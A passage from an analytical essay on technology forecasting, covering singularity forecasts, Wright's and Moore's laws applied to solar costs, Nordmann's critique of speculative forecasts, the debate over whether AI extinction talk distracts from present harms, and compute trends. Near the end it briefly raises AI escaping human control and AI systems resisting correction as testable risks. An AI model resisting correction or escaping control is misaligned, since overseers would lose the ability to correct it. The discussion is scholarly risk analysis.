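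| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2009 | 2033 |
| 2nd | 2015 | 2078 |
| 3rd | 2018 | 2146 |
| 4th | 2020 | 2270 |
| 5th | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, found none of the five milestones that the exponential fit predicted by 2021, and took this as support for the logistic fit. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. It came 28 years after the Internet, whereas the exponential fit had predicted a gap of 14 years and his own logistic forecast a gap of 38. He fitted a new curve, with a list from ChatGPT among his sources, and now expects the next milestone around 2050.

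So the logistic fit came closer, but this isn't much of a test. The old curve peaked at the Internet and the new one peaks close to AI, so each time Modis has done the exercise, the peak has fallen at roughly the present. Modis also decides what counts as a milestone.

He had mixed results when he fitted logistic curves to things people can count. Using data up to 1988, he projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths, and it did so at about that share in the mid-1990s. But in 2012 he wrote that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and it has since passed 90%.

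His forecast for chips also failed. He reasoned that because Moore expected only three more generations, transistor counts would grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 7 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold rise. Doubling every two years would have produced a 32-fold rise, so a simple exponential forecast was also wrong.

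The ceiling of a growth curve is hard to estimate from its early part, as world population shows. Modis estimates a ceiling of about 9 billion people from twentieth-century data, but 1.75 trillion from data that go back to the time of Christ in steps too coarse to show the recent slowdown.

### Does intelligence follow from hardware?

Even a perfect forecast of computing power wouldn't give a date for human-level AI, because someone also has to write or train the software. There is no record of intelligence per dollar going back to 1900, as there is for computing power.

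Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this point in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

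Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. In extracts that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they argue that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories have to become. Progress in understanding the brain would therefore slow down just when Kurzweil's forecast required it to speed up.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, accused Allen of not having read *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil had written that 2005 book to answer objections like Allen's, including the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". He cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it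 looks, because the genome that describes how to build it compresses to about 50 million bytes.

The genome argument isn't convincing, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The planning problem is better evidence, because it shows that software can improve faster than hardware, at least on a task where everyone agrees what counts as a better answer.

Later developments count against the complexity brake, though they did not follow the path Kurzweil expected. Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Kurzweil had expected engineers to find much of that software by reverse-engineering the brain. Developers instead built today's language models from scratch, by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and they still understand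 rather little of how the models work, let alone the brain. AI Impacts had already noted that Allen gave no measure of how fast research on building AI from scratch was moving, without which nobody could tell whether that approach would succeed by 2045.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI systems may improve themselves, but asks why the improvement should keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He finds that leading philosophical defenders of the idea assume this growth more than they argue for it. He objects that good ideas get harder to find, as has happened with chips, that the slowest step in a process limits the whole, and that physical resources run out. He adds that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to hardware. Chess programs, for instance,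 have needed exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate.

The evidence from chips supports Thorstad less than it seems to. In the model from the previous section, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers divided by A^b, and growth is explosive if b is below 1. Chip density grew at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so A^b must have risen 18-fold too. Density doubled 20 to 25 times over that period, which implies that b is about 0.2. Ideas did get harder to find, but slowly relative to the gains they produced. If AI could do all the research on chips and the number of AI researchers grew in proportion to chip density, progress would speed up rather than stall.

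Both conditions are hard to meet, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory, is strong here. The 0.2 figure also doesn't measure how quickly research on AI itself gets harder, and that rate may be quite different.

His chess example raises a problem for both sides because intelligence has no agreed unit. A steady gain in rating points looks like slow progress, but every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the same gain is exponential when measured in odds. The claim that machines will become "orders of magnitude" more intelligent has no clear meaning unless the scale is specified. The weaker claim of transformative change avoids this problem because it can rest on the number of AI researchers rather than their intelligence.

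## Solar panel prices and tests of extrapolation across many technologies

Moore's law is only one trend, and people remember it because it lasted. Judging how often technological trends continue requires a larger sample that includes forgotten trends too. Researchers have built such samples from the prices of products such as transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and have used them to test how well extrapolation would have predicted later prices. The best-known application is to solar panels, where extrapolating a simple trend predicted prices much better than the models that inform climate policy did.

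### What modellers expected of solar power

Integrated assessment models combine the energy system with the economy, and modellers use them to find affordable ways of meeting climate targets. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections that nine teams made with these models of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

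If prices had fallen by 2.6% a year, as the average projection assumed, solar systems would have been 23% cheaper in 2020 than in 2010. They were about 80% cheaper. The average projected price for 2020 was therefore about four times too high, and even the most optimistic projection was more than two and a half times too high.

The scenarios were projections, so they depended on conditions that might not have held. This only partly excuses their errors, because they covered a range of climate policies and all were wrong in the same direction.

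The modellers knew about the trend, and many of their models had falling costs built in. But they added limits by hand, such as a floor below which the cost could never go or a maximum speed at which countries could install panels. They did this because in such a model cheaper panels sell better, and higher sales make panels cheaper still, so without limits the model can project panels being installed faster than anyone could build them. Nobody knew where the limits should be, however, and Way and colleagues show that real costs repeatedly fell below the floors. The modellers had set their limits much too tight, which is the opposite of the error in von Foerster's equation, which left out a limit that mattered.

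A forecast published in 2010, which simply extended the relation between cost and production, came far closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models did. (The models did better on established technologies such as fossil fuels.)

### Wright's law and Moore's law

The relation used in that forecast is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who published a study of the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. If x is the number of units ever produced and c is the cost of a unit, then

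c = ax^(−w)

where a and w are constants estimated from data. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by the same share every time. This share is the learning rate. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. People now apply his law to products whose designs keep changing.

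The generalised form of Moore's law ignores production and assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. It agrees with Wright's law as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, estimates a learning rate of 34% for solar systems. Suppose a system costs $1,000 and cumulative production doubles every two years. After four years the cost is 1,000 × 0.66², or $436, a fall of about 19% a year. If each doubling then takes four years, Wright's law gives a cost of $190 after another eight years, while Moore's law continues at 19% a year and gives $83.

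Past data rarely show which law is right, because successful technologies often grow exponentially for decades. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one of these two laws forecast too much progress, the other usually did too, so their agreement adds little confidence.

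The choice does matter for policy. If Wright's law describes cause and effect, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, whereas under Moore's law it could get the same price by waiting. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law because it fits the intuition that more effort brings more progress. They grant that production doesn't directly lower costs but tends to accompany things that do, such as research. Lower prices also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

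### Solar costs since 2020

Dardour and colleagues put the average cost of a large solar plant at $5,399 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010, $1,069 in 2020 and $667 in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. The average yearly fall slowed from 15% between 2010 and 2020 to 9% between 2020 and 2025.

Wright's law predicts some of this slowing. World solar capacity grew from roughly 40 gigawatts in 2010 to 700 in 2020, a little over four doublings, and then to about 2,400 by the end of 2025, less than two doublings. But each doubling has also reduced costs by less, from about 32% in the 2010s to just under a quarter since. On these figures, slower growth in capacity accounts for only about a third of the slowdown.

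The rest could be a lasting fall in the learning rate or noise, since five years is a short time in this market. Solar panel prices fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had expanded so much that they sold close to or below cost. Panel prices then rose by 5 to 14% in early 2026. Dardour and colleagues project a plant cost of $351 per kilowatt by 2035, a fall of about 6% a year, but describe the figure as indicative rather than predictive.

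### How fast the errors grow

A trend forecast is much more useful if it comes with an estimate of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Fitting a straight line through all the points instead implies that cost returns to the line after each shock. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so a glut that halves the price today also halves the forecast for every later year.

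To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the average change over the last m years. Two kinds of error then build up. New shocks add τK² to the variance. The estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, which adds τ²K²/m. The total is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table applies this to a 20-year record with shocks of about 10% a year. The last column shows the factor by which a forecast is off if its error is one standard deviation.

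| Years ahead | Variance, in units of K² | Share due to the drift estimate | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 40 | 120 | 67% | 3.0 times |
| 100 | 600 | 83% | 12 times |

When the horizon equals the length of the record, the shocks and the error in the drift estimate contribute equally to the variance of the forecast error. Doubling the horizon from there triples the variance. Far beyond the record, the error in the logarithm grows almost in proportion to the horizon, so the factor by which the forecast is wrong grows exponentially.

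For the hindcast, Farmer and Lafond started from every possible year in 53 price histories. They estimated the drift from just five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and chose its value to match the errors, which partly explains the close fit that resulted. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

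This is still a good result, since the longest forecasts ran to four times the length of the record used to make them. The main weakness is the assumption that the true drift never changes. Von Foerster had almost two thousand years of data and forecast less than seventy years ahead, so a formula like this one would have widened his margin of error very little to allow for error in the estimated trend. His forecast failed because the growth rate changed. Farmer and Lafond reply that some of their price histories contain such breaks, but that these were neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. I think that is a fair answer for forecasts of up to 20 years, but it provides little evidence about forecasts of 50 years.

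Their own forecast for solar modules started from 82 cents per watt in 2013 and assumed a fall of about 10% a year, which gives 25 cents in 2025, or roughly 34 cents in 2025 money. According to Dardour and colleagues, modules on sale in Europe in early 2026 cost between 7 and 25 cents per watt, depending on the type, so even the most expensive were below the central forecast. But the forecast range was so wide that almost any plausible price would have fallen within it. Two standard deviations either side of the central estimate for 2025 run from about 5 cents to $1.27 in 2013 money.

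### Experts against models

The usual alternative to extrapolation is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for estimates and how confident they are in them. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared this method with Wright's law and Moore's law on six energy technologies. They generated forecasts from various past years and checked them against actual costs in 2019. The two laws' central estimates were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. The experts' ranges for 2030 are generally narrower than the models', which is a concern because the experts' earlier ranges missed the actual costs more often.

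Experts and models both underestimated progress on almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Farmer and Lafond had found that extrapolation slightly overestimated progress at long horizons, in a sample of mostly chemicals. Extrapolation evidently has no constant bias that a forecaster could correct for.

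Models also need data. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that experts are often the only source of information on an emerging technology, because nobody has yet collected a price history for it. Extrapolating trends predicted solar power prices better than experts did, but this doesn't show that it would do so for a new technology.

The papers that support extrapolation are also not fully independent of one another. Farmer co-wrote four of them and Way two, and the papers use overlapping data.

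### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster in the past wouldn't have had. This method could easily exclude a technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten, which is the kind of case where extrapolation fails. Coal power plants, for example, went through such a reversal, with construction costs that fell for much of the twentieth century and began to rise around 1980.

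Nuclear power is the most important of the 13. Its first commercial plant opened in 1956, two years before the first practical use of solar cells on a satellite. Solar modules have since become more than two thousand times cheaper, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has doubled or tripled. Knowing only that technologies usually get cheaper, nobody could have predicted this difference. But the experts did badly in this case too, underestimating American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades.

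Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide, for example, has not become any cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. Yet about four fifths of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's database (53 of 66) improved. Its compilers took whatever price histories they could find, and people are more likely to keep long records for products that succeed, so the database is not a random sample. About three quarters of the 53 are chemicals and metals, and the chemical data come largely from a book published in 1972, a year before an oil crisis drove up the cost of the raw materials.

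Error bars based on technologies that survived long enough to leave data are probably too narrow for a technology with a short record, because many short runs of improvement may have ended without leaving any. This selection effect matters less for a technology that has already improved steadily for thirty years, as solar power had by 2010.

These studies also supply little of the mechanism that Norton asks for. Way and colleagues say that nobody can yet forecast costs from first principles. Modular technologies, which factories can mass-produce as identical units, seem to improve faster than others, but modularity explains only a small part of the difference in their rates of improvement. The case for extrapolating solar prices rested mostly on the long record of those prices and on how similar trends had behaved.

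### From a price to its effects

A correct forecast of module prices would not have correctly predicted the price of solar electricity. Modules became about two thirds cheaper between 2022 and 2024, but according to figures from Dardour and colleagues, the cost of a complete plant fell by only 26% and the cost of its electricity by 14%. A plant also needs land, cables, labour and a loan. In 2025 plants became another 6% cheaper, but the cost of their electricity stayed at about $44 per megawatt-hour, mainly because borrowing became more expensive.

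Forecasting how much solar power people will use is even harder. In an aside, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation will be wrong by a wide margin. They had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. They also contrasted their figure with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of electricity in 2050, and that share now looks far too low.

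Way and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a scenario for how quickly countries install solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, and forecasting only the costs that would follow. By their estimate, replacing fossil fuels by around 2050 has about an 80% chance of being cheaper than continuing to rely on them. This is a projection, and it doesn't include the probability that countries will make the switch. They expect the switch to require strong policies as well as low prices.

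Predicting which inventions will matter is harder still. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies that the magazine MIT Technology Review had picked, and judged the forecasts poor. Researchers could test thousands of price forecasts because prices have a unit and a yearly record. No comparable record exists for a technology's effects on society, which can differ greatly from what its price suggests. Someone who had known in 2010 exactly how cheap solar panels would become might reasonably have expected the world to burn less coal in 2025 than in 2010, but it burned more.

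## Human enhancement and the objection that a forecast is speculative

Critics often dismiss forecasts of immortality, mind-reading machines and superhuman intelligence as speculative. Nobody has achieved any of these things, so the forecasts have no past record to extrapolate from, whereas solar panels had decades of recorded prices before anyone forecast how cheap they would become. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann developed this objection in a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules.

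Some enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to change almost everything. According to MacDonald's *Nanotech is Novel; the Ethical Issues Are Not*, they promised "nanoassemblers" that would turn coal into diamonds and grass clippings into beef. Others expected human enhancement, meaning technology that would free people from the physical and mental limits of their species. Ethicists began to debate whether everyone would have a right to enhancement. Nordmann thought both sides were making the same mistake.

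### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes arguments that start from a possible technology and end by demanding action now. For example, if doctors could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That question is legitimate, but it can turn into the claim that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder. By then the speaker is assuming that the treatment is possible, which was an open question at the start.

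Arguing that a technology would have a certain consequence, and then expecting that consequence, treats a conditional projection as a forecast. If A is the technology and B its consequence, the probability that A arrives and leads to B is P(A) × P(B given A). A careful argument that B would follow from A can bring the second factor close to 1, but it doesn't change the first. If P(A) is 2%, the product can't exceed 2%.

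Nordmann identified several ways in which writers dropped the "if" from conditional forecasts. A 2006 Guardian article predicted routine brain implants within 30 years and said this was not far-fetched because it was the most conservative of the scenarios under discussion. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that farming, plumbing and clothes were already attempts to transcend human nature, which makes enhancement look like one more small step. Nordmann replied that plumbing makes the world easier for people with ordinary bodies without changing those bodies.

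Nordmann also objects to trend charts. His example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. These systems transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. The participants thought that, at a similar rate of progress, the systems might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann complains that people accept such reasoning only because Moore's law has made it familiar.

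The phrase "a similar rate of progress" could mean that the speed keeps multiplying by 20 every four years or that it keeps rising by the same amount each year, and two measurements can't show which is right. At eight bits a letter, ordinary speech runs at about 6,000 bits a minute. The speed would have passed that in about 2013 if it had kept multiplying, but would have reached only about 170 bits a minute by 2020 if it had risen by the same amount each year.

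Nordmann next objects that enthusiasts confuse physical possibility with technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it doesn't contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if humans can build it. Living cells contain molecular machines that assemble other molecules, so assemblers of some kind are physically possible, but it doesn't follow that engineers can build one that makes diamonds out of coal.

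Nordmann also thinks that ethical concern is "a scarce resource". While ethicists discussed machines that would read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that act on the brain. This treatment, deep-brain stimulation, relieves tremors and severe depression, and it can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He thinks it deserved the attention that the thought-reading machines were getting. He adds that debating an imagined technology makes it seem more credible, even when the debaters condemn it.

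### Why Nordmann accepts forecasts of global warming

In a footnote, Nordmann considers the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. It has the same grammatical form as the arguments he attacks, but he says people responded by asking whether the trend would continue and whether anyone could stop it, not by developing an ethics of life under water. Those are questions about the past and present. He adds that warming forecasts don't assume new capabilities or scientific breakthroughs, and that the extrapolation comes from a physical model.

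Nordmann asks for much the same thing as Norton, a reason in the domain itself to expect the trend to continue. This test is more useful than sorting forecasts into certain and uncertain ones. But Nordmann underrates the value of preparing for outcomes that people don't particularly expect. In 2008 a Dutch government committee advised planning for a sea-level rise of up to 1.3 metres by 2100, which it presented as a plausible upper limit, not the most likely outcome. Few people would call that planning a waste of concern.

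Nordmann also suggests recognising a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether it underwrites research that already has funding. Forecasts of superhuman AI now pass that test, because several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build it and spend tens of billions of dollars a year. By Nordmann's standard, these forecasts have become a proper subject for scrutiny, which they arguably were not in 2007, though funding doesn't make them true, as seventy years of work on fusion power show.

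### Preparing for unlikely outcomes

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation is a side issue. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever does the most good, which depends only partly on how likely an outcome is. A severe enough outcome can merit preparation even if it is unlikely. For example, a danger with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people is worse than one with a 90% chance of killing five, because the expected losses are 10 deaths and 4.5 deaths respectively.

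Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that defenders of speculation overlook opportunity costs, since time spent on remote dangers can't be spent on present ones. This is true but doesn't refute Roache, because anyone trying to do the most good has to count those costs anyway. A better objection is that the comparison also depends on how much early work can achieve. If early work would prevent 0.1% of the expected loss from the unlikely danger and 1% of the loss from the likely one, it would save 0.01 lives from the unlikely danger and 0.045 from the likely one, which reverses the order. When nobody knows how a technology would work, ethicists may have little useful to say about it yet.

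However, waiting can make a technology harder to steer. *Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can steer a technology most easily when it is new, which is also when they know least about its effects. Early work therefore makes most sense where preparation would take longer than the warning time.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, applies an argument like Roache's to AI. The more disastrous a failure would be, he says, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the human species, Price suggests a crude upper limit on risk taken from commercial aviation,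 about one serious accident in 10 million flights. It isn't clear whether a flight would correspond to a new AI model, a year of use or the whole technology.

Price anticipates the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed it could cause a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But critics dispute whether those probabilities have any basis, so his principle can't settle whether the forecasts are speculative. It also doesn't determine how much to give up for safety, since stopping a useful technology by mistake does harm too.

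Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a position between Nordmann's and Roache's. He accepts speculation about future technologies if those who speculate clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he calls it explorative philosophy and denies that it can ever be applied ethics. For example, imagining people who never age might teach us something about what makes a life good without helping a government decide what to regulate. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School makes the same distinction, arguing that abstract examples of idealised technologies can't yield practical recommendations.

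Nordmann doesn't object to philosophers taking far-fetched scenarios seriously enough to learn from them, provided they don't start believing them. Roache's argument depends on more than exploring such scenarios, because comparing dangers requires at least a rough estimate of how probable they are.

### Four charges in one word

The objection that a forecast is speculative is hard to answer because "speculative" can mean so many things. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of AI forecasts, Grba (2025) defines speculation as "conceptualizing beyond the factual", which covers every forecast, including weather forecasts.

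Philosophers of science have tried to define speculation more exactly. In a 2019 book, Peter Achinstein holds that people speculate when they introduce an assumption without knowing of any evidence for it. Adrian Currie thinks that definitions based on evidence overlook the purpose of speculation. A guess without evidence can be productive if it leads to new research but a nuisance if someone bases policy on it. Their work helps to separate four charges: that a forecast has no evidence, that it is improbable, that nobody could test it, and that it is a distraction.

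Critics can fairly say that a forecast lacks evidence when the forecaster can only describe the outcome. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. He listed the domed cities and jet-pack commuting that futurists had promised when he was a child. He was right, but his point doesn't apply to a forecast supported by evidence, such as a measured trend with a known mechanism. To answer the objection, a forecaster needs to provide evidence of that kind.

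Achinstein sets a high standard for evidence, on which a fact is evidence for a claim only if it makes the claim more likely than not. By that standard, nobody can have evidence that a disaster will happen if its chance is 10%, though they can have excellent evidence that the chance is 10%. So a critic who sees no evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe and a defender who sees evidence of a serious risk could both be right.

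Lack of evidence is also different from low probability. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, you have no evidence that it landed heads, but heads is not improbable. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The charge that the claim is very unlikely is separate from the charge that it is speculative, and needs its own evidence.

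Nordmann runs into this problem when he criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann took this as an attempt to treat the possibility as likely merely because nobody could rule it out, and compared it with creationists' demand for equal treatment. But Bostrom's point holds, because a confident forecast that something won't exist in 44 years needs as much support as one that it will.

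Improbability is a fair objection to a forecaster who presents an unlikely outcome as the expected one. Detailed scenarios are especially vulnerable to this objection. A scenario with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 35% chance of happening as described. The forecaster can reply by showing that many different routes lead to the same outcome, or can accept the low probability and argue, as Roache does, that the stakes justify preparation.

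Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, which usually means the risk of human extinction. They concluded that forecasts of AI escaping human control can't be proved or disproved, and that readers can only judge how plausible they are. This criticism is fair for some of the papers. One dates the start of AI's long-term effects to when machines become self-conscious, which nobody has an agreed way to detect.

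A forecaster can answer this objection by saying in advance what would count against the forecast, as Vinge did when he described how hardware would level off if he was wrong. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, but researchers can test for its preconditions by checking whether AI systems resist correction or can carry out long plans without help. Bareis and colleagues searched only two databases of academic journals, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so the most testable versions of these claims may have appeared outside their sample.

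Unlike the others, the charge of distraction concerns the effects of discussing a forecast, so it could be fair even if the forecast is true. It holds only if the discussion draws attention away from other problems and that attention would have done more good there. Researchers can test the first condition with data, and they have begun to collect some for AI.

### Does talk of AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

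In June 2023, soon after leading AI scientists and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction, the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. They and other critics wanted attention to go to harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Swoboda and colleagues set this argument out in steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The next is that these effects distract from real harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

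They find the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 and signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches, held steady or grew, and organisations in the field continued to receive funding. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some trade-offs may exist. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

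These facts show that present harms still get attention, but not how much they would have got without the talk of extinction. Funding for AI ethics could grow every year and still be lower than it would have been otherwise. Newsom's veto doesn't settle this either, because legislators and campaigners had already spent months on the bill.

The other side's case is no better documented. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. That is hard to believe, because Andreessen published an essay in 2023 dismissing such fears, and Vance told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

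Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated various outcomes on measures including how likely each was and how much it would matter.

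Reading about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared in the third, larger experiment.

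This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that frightening headlines make people forget about bias and misinformation. But participants can rate every danger highly, while parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

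Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to engage the public in AI policy, argue that such warnings have produced no sustained mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If so, they can't have diverted much of the public's attention, though they could still have diverted experts and officials.

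### What became of the speculative technologies

The forecast that brain–computer interfaces would match natural speech by 2020 was too optimistic. In 2021 researchers reported a record of about 90 characters a minute, or about 720 bits by Nordmann's conversion. In 2023 two teams in California reported implants that reached 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Still, someone who had dismissed the forecast and expected steady yearly gains would have been further from the actual result.

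Nordmann argued in 2007 that no existing trend led from spelling by concentration to communicating thoughts. The implants of 2023 partly support him, because they detect attempts to speak, not thoughts in general. In 2025, however, a team at Stanford reported decoding some sentences that people had only imagined saying. Nordmann had given the worry that such research threatened mental privacy as an example of an "if" turning into a "then", but the Stanford team tested a safeguard against that threat, a password that users had to think of before the device would decode anything.

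In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Critics came to cite this as a standard example of hype. On a generous reading, the prediction came true in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Mathematicians have since proved major theorems with AI, so the prediction no longer needs a generous reading to count as true. Simon and Newell were right about what would happen, but their date, which mattered most to anyone planning in 1958, was at least 28 years too early.

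In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular assemblers, general-purpose machines that build products molecule by molecule. Forty years later, nobody has built one. But the forecast Nordmann criticised in 2007 put molecular manufacturing 20 to 50 years away, so the forecast period only begins in 2027. A forecast with such a wide range cannot be refuted for decades, and in the meantime it gives planners very little to work with.

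Nobody has uploaded a human mind to a computer. Researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and one of an adult fruit fly with about 139,000 in 2024. Between those dates, the size of the largest mapped brain doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the same pace would give a complete map in about 2107. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast of more than eighty years, and mapping a brain may be easier than simulating it. After forty years with the worm's wiring diagram, researchers still can't reproduce all of the worm's behaviour in a simulation.

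## Training compute and forecasts of when AI becomes transformative

Forecasts of transformative AI are based on far more data than forecasts of mind uploading. Most of the data concern training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train an AI model. But predicting a date also requires a threshold, as it did at Vinge's workshop. Here the threshold is the amount of compute transformative AI would need, which nobody has measured, so forecasters have had to estimate it indirectly.

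### Compute, chips, money and algorithms

"Compute is growing fast" can refer to any of several trends with quite different growth rates. The research group Epoch AI tracks most of them. The first three rows below come from its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the figure for all installed chips comes from its *Data Insights*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
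| Compute for the largest language-model training runs | 5 times | 5 months |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 21 months |
| Capacity of newly sold AI chips | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Capacity of all AI chips, latest year | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times | 8 months |

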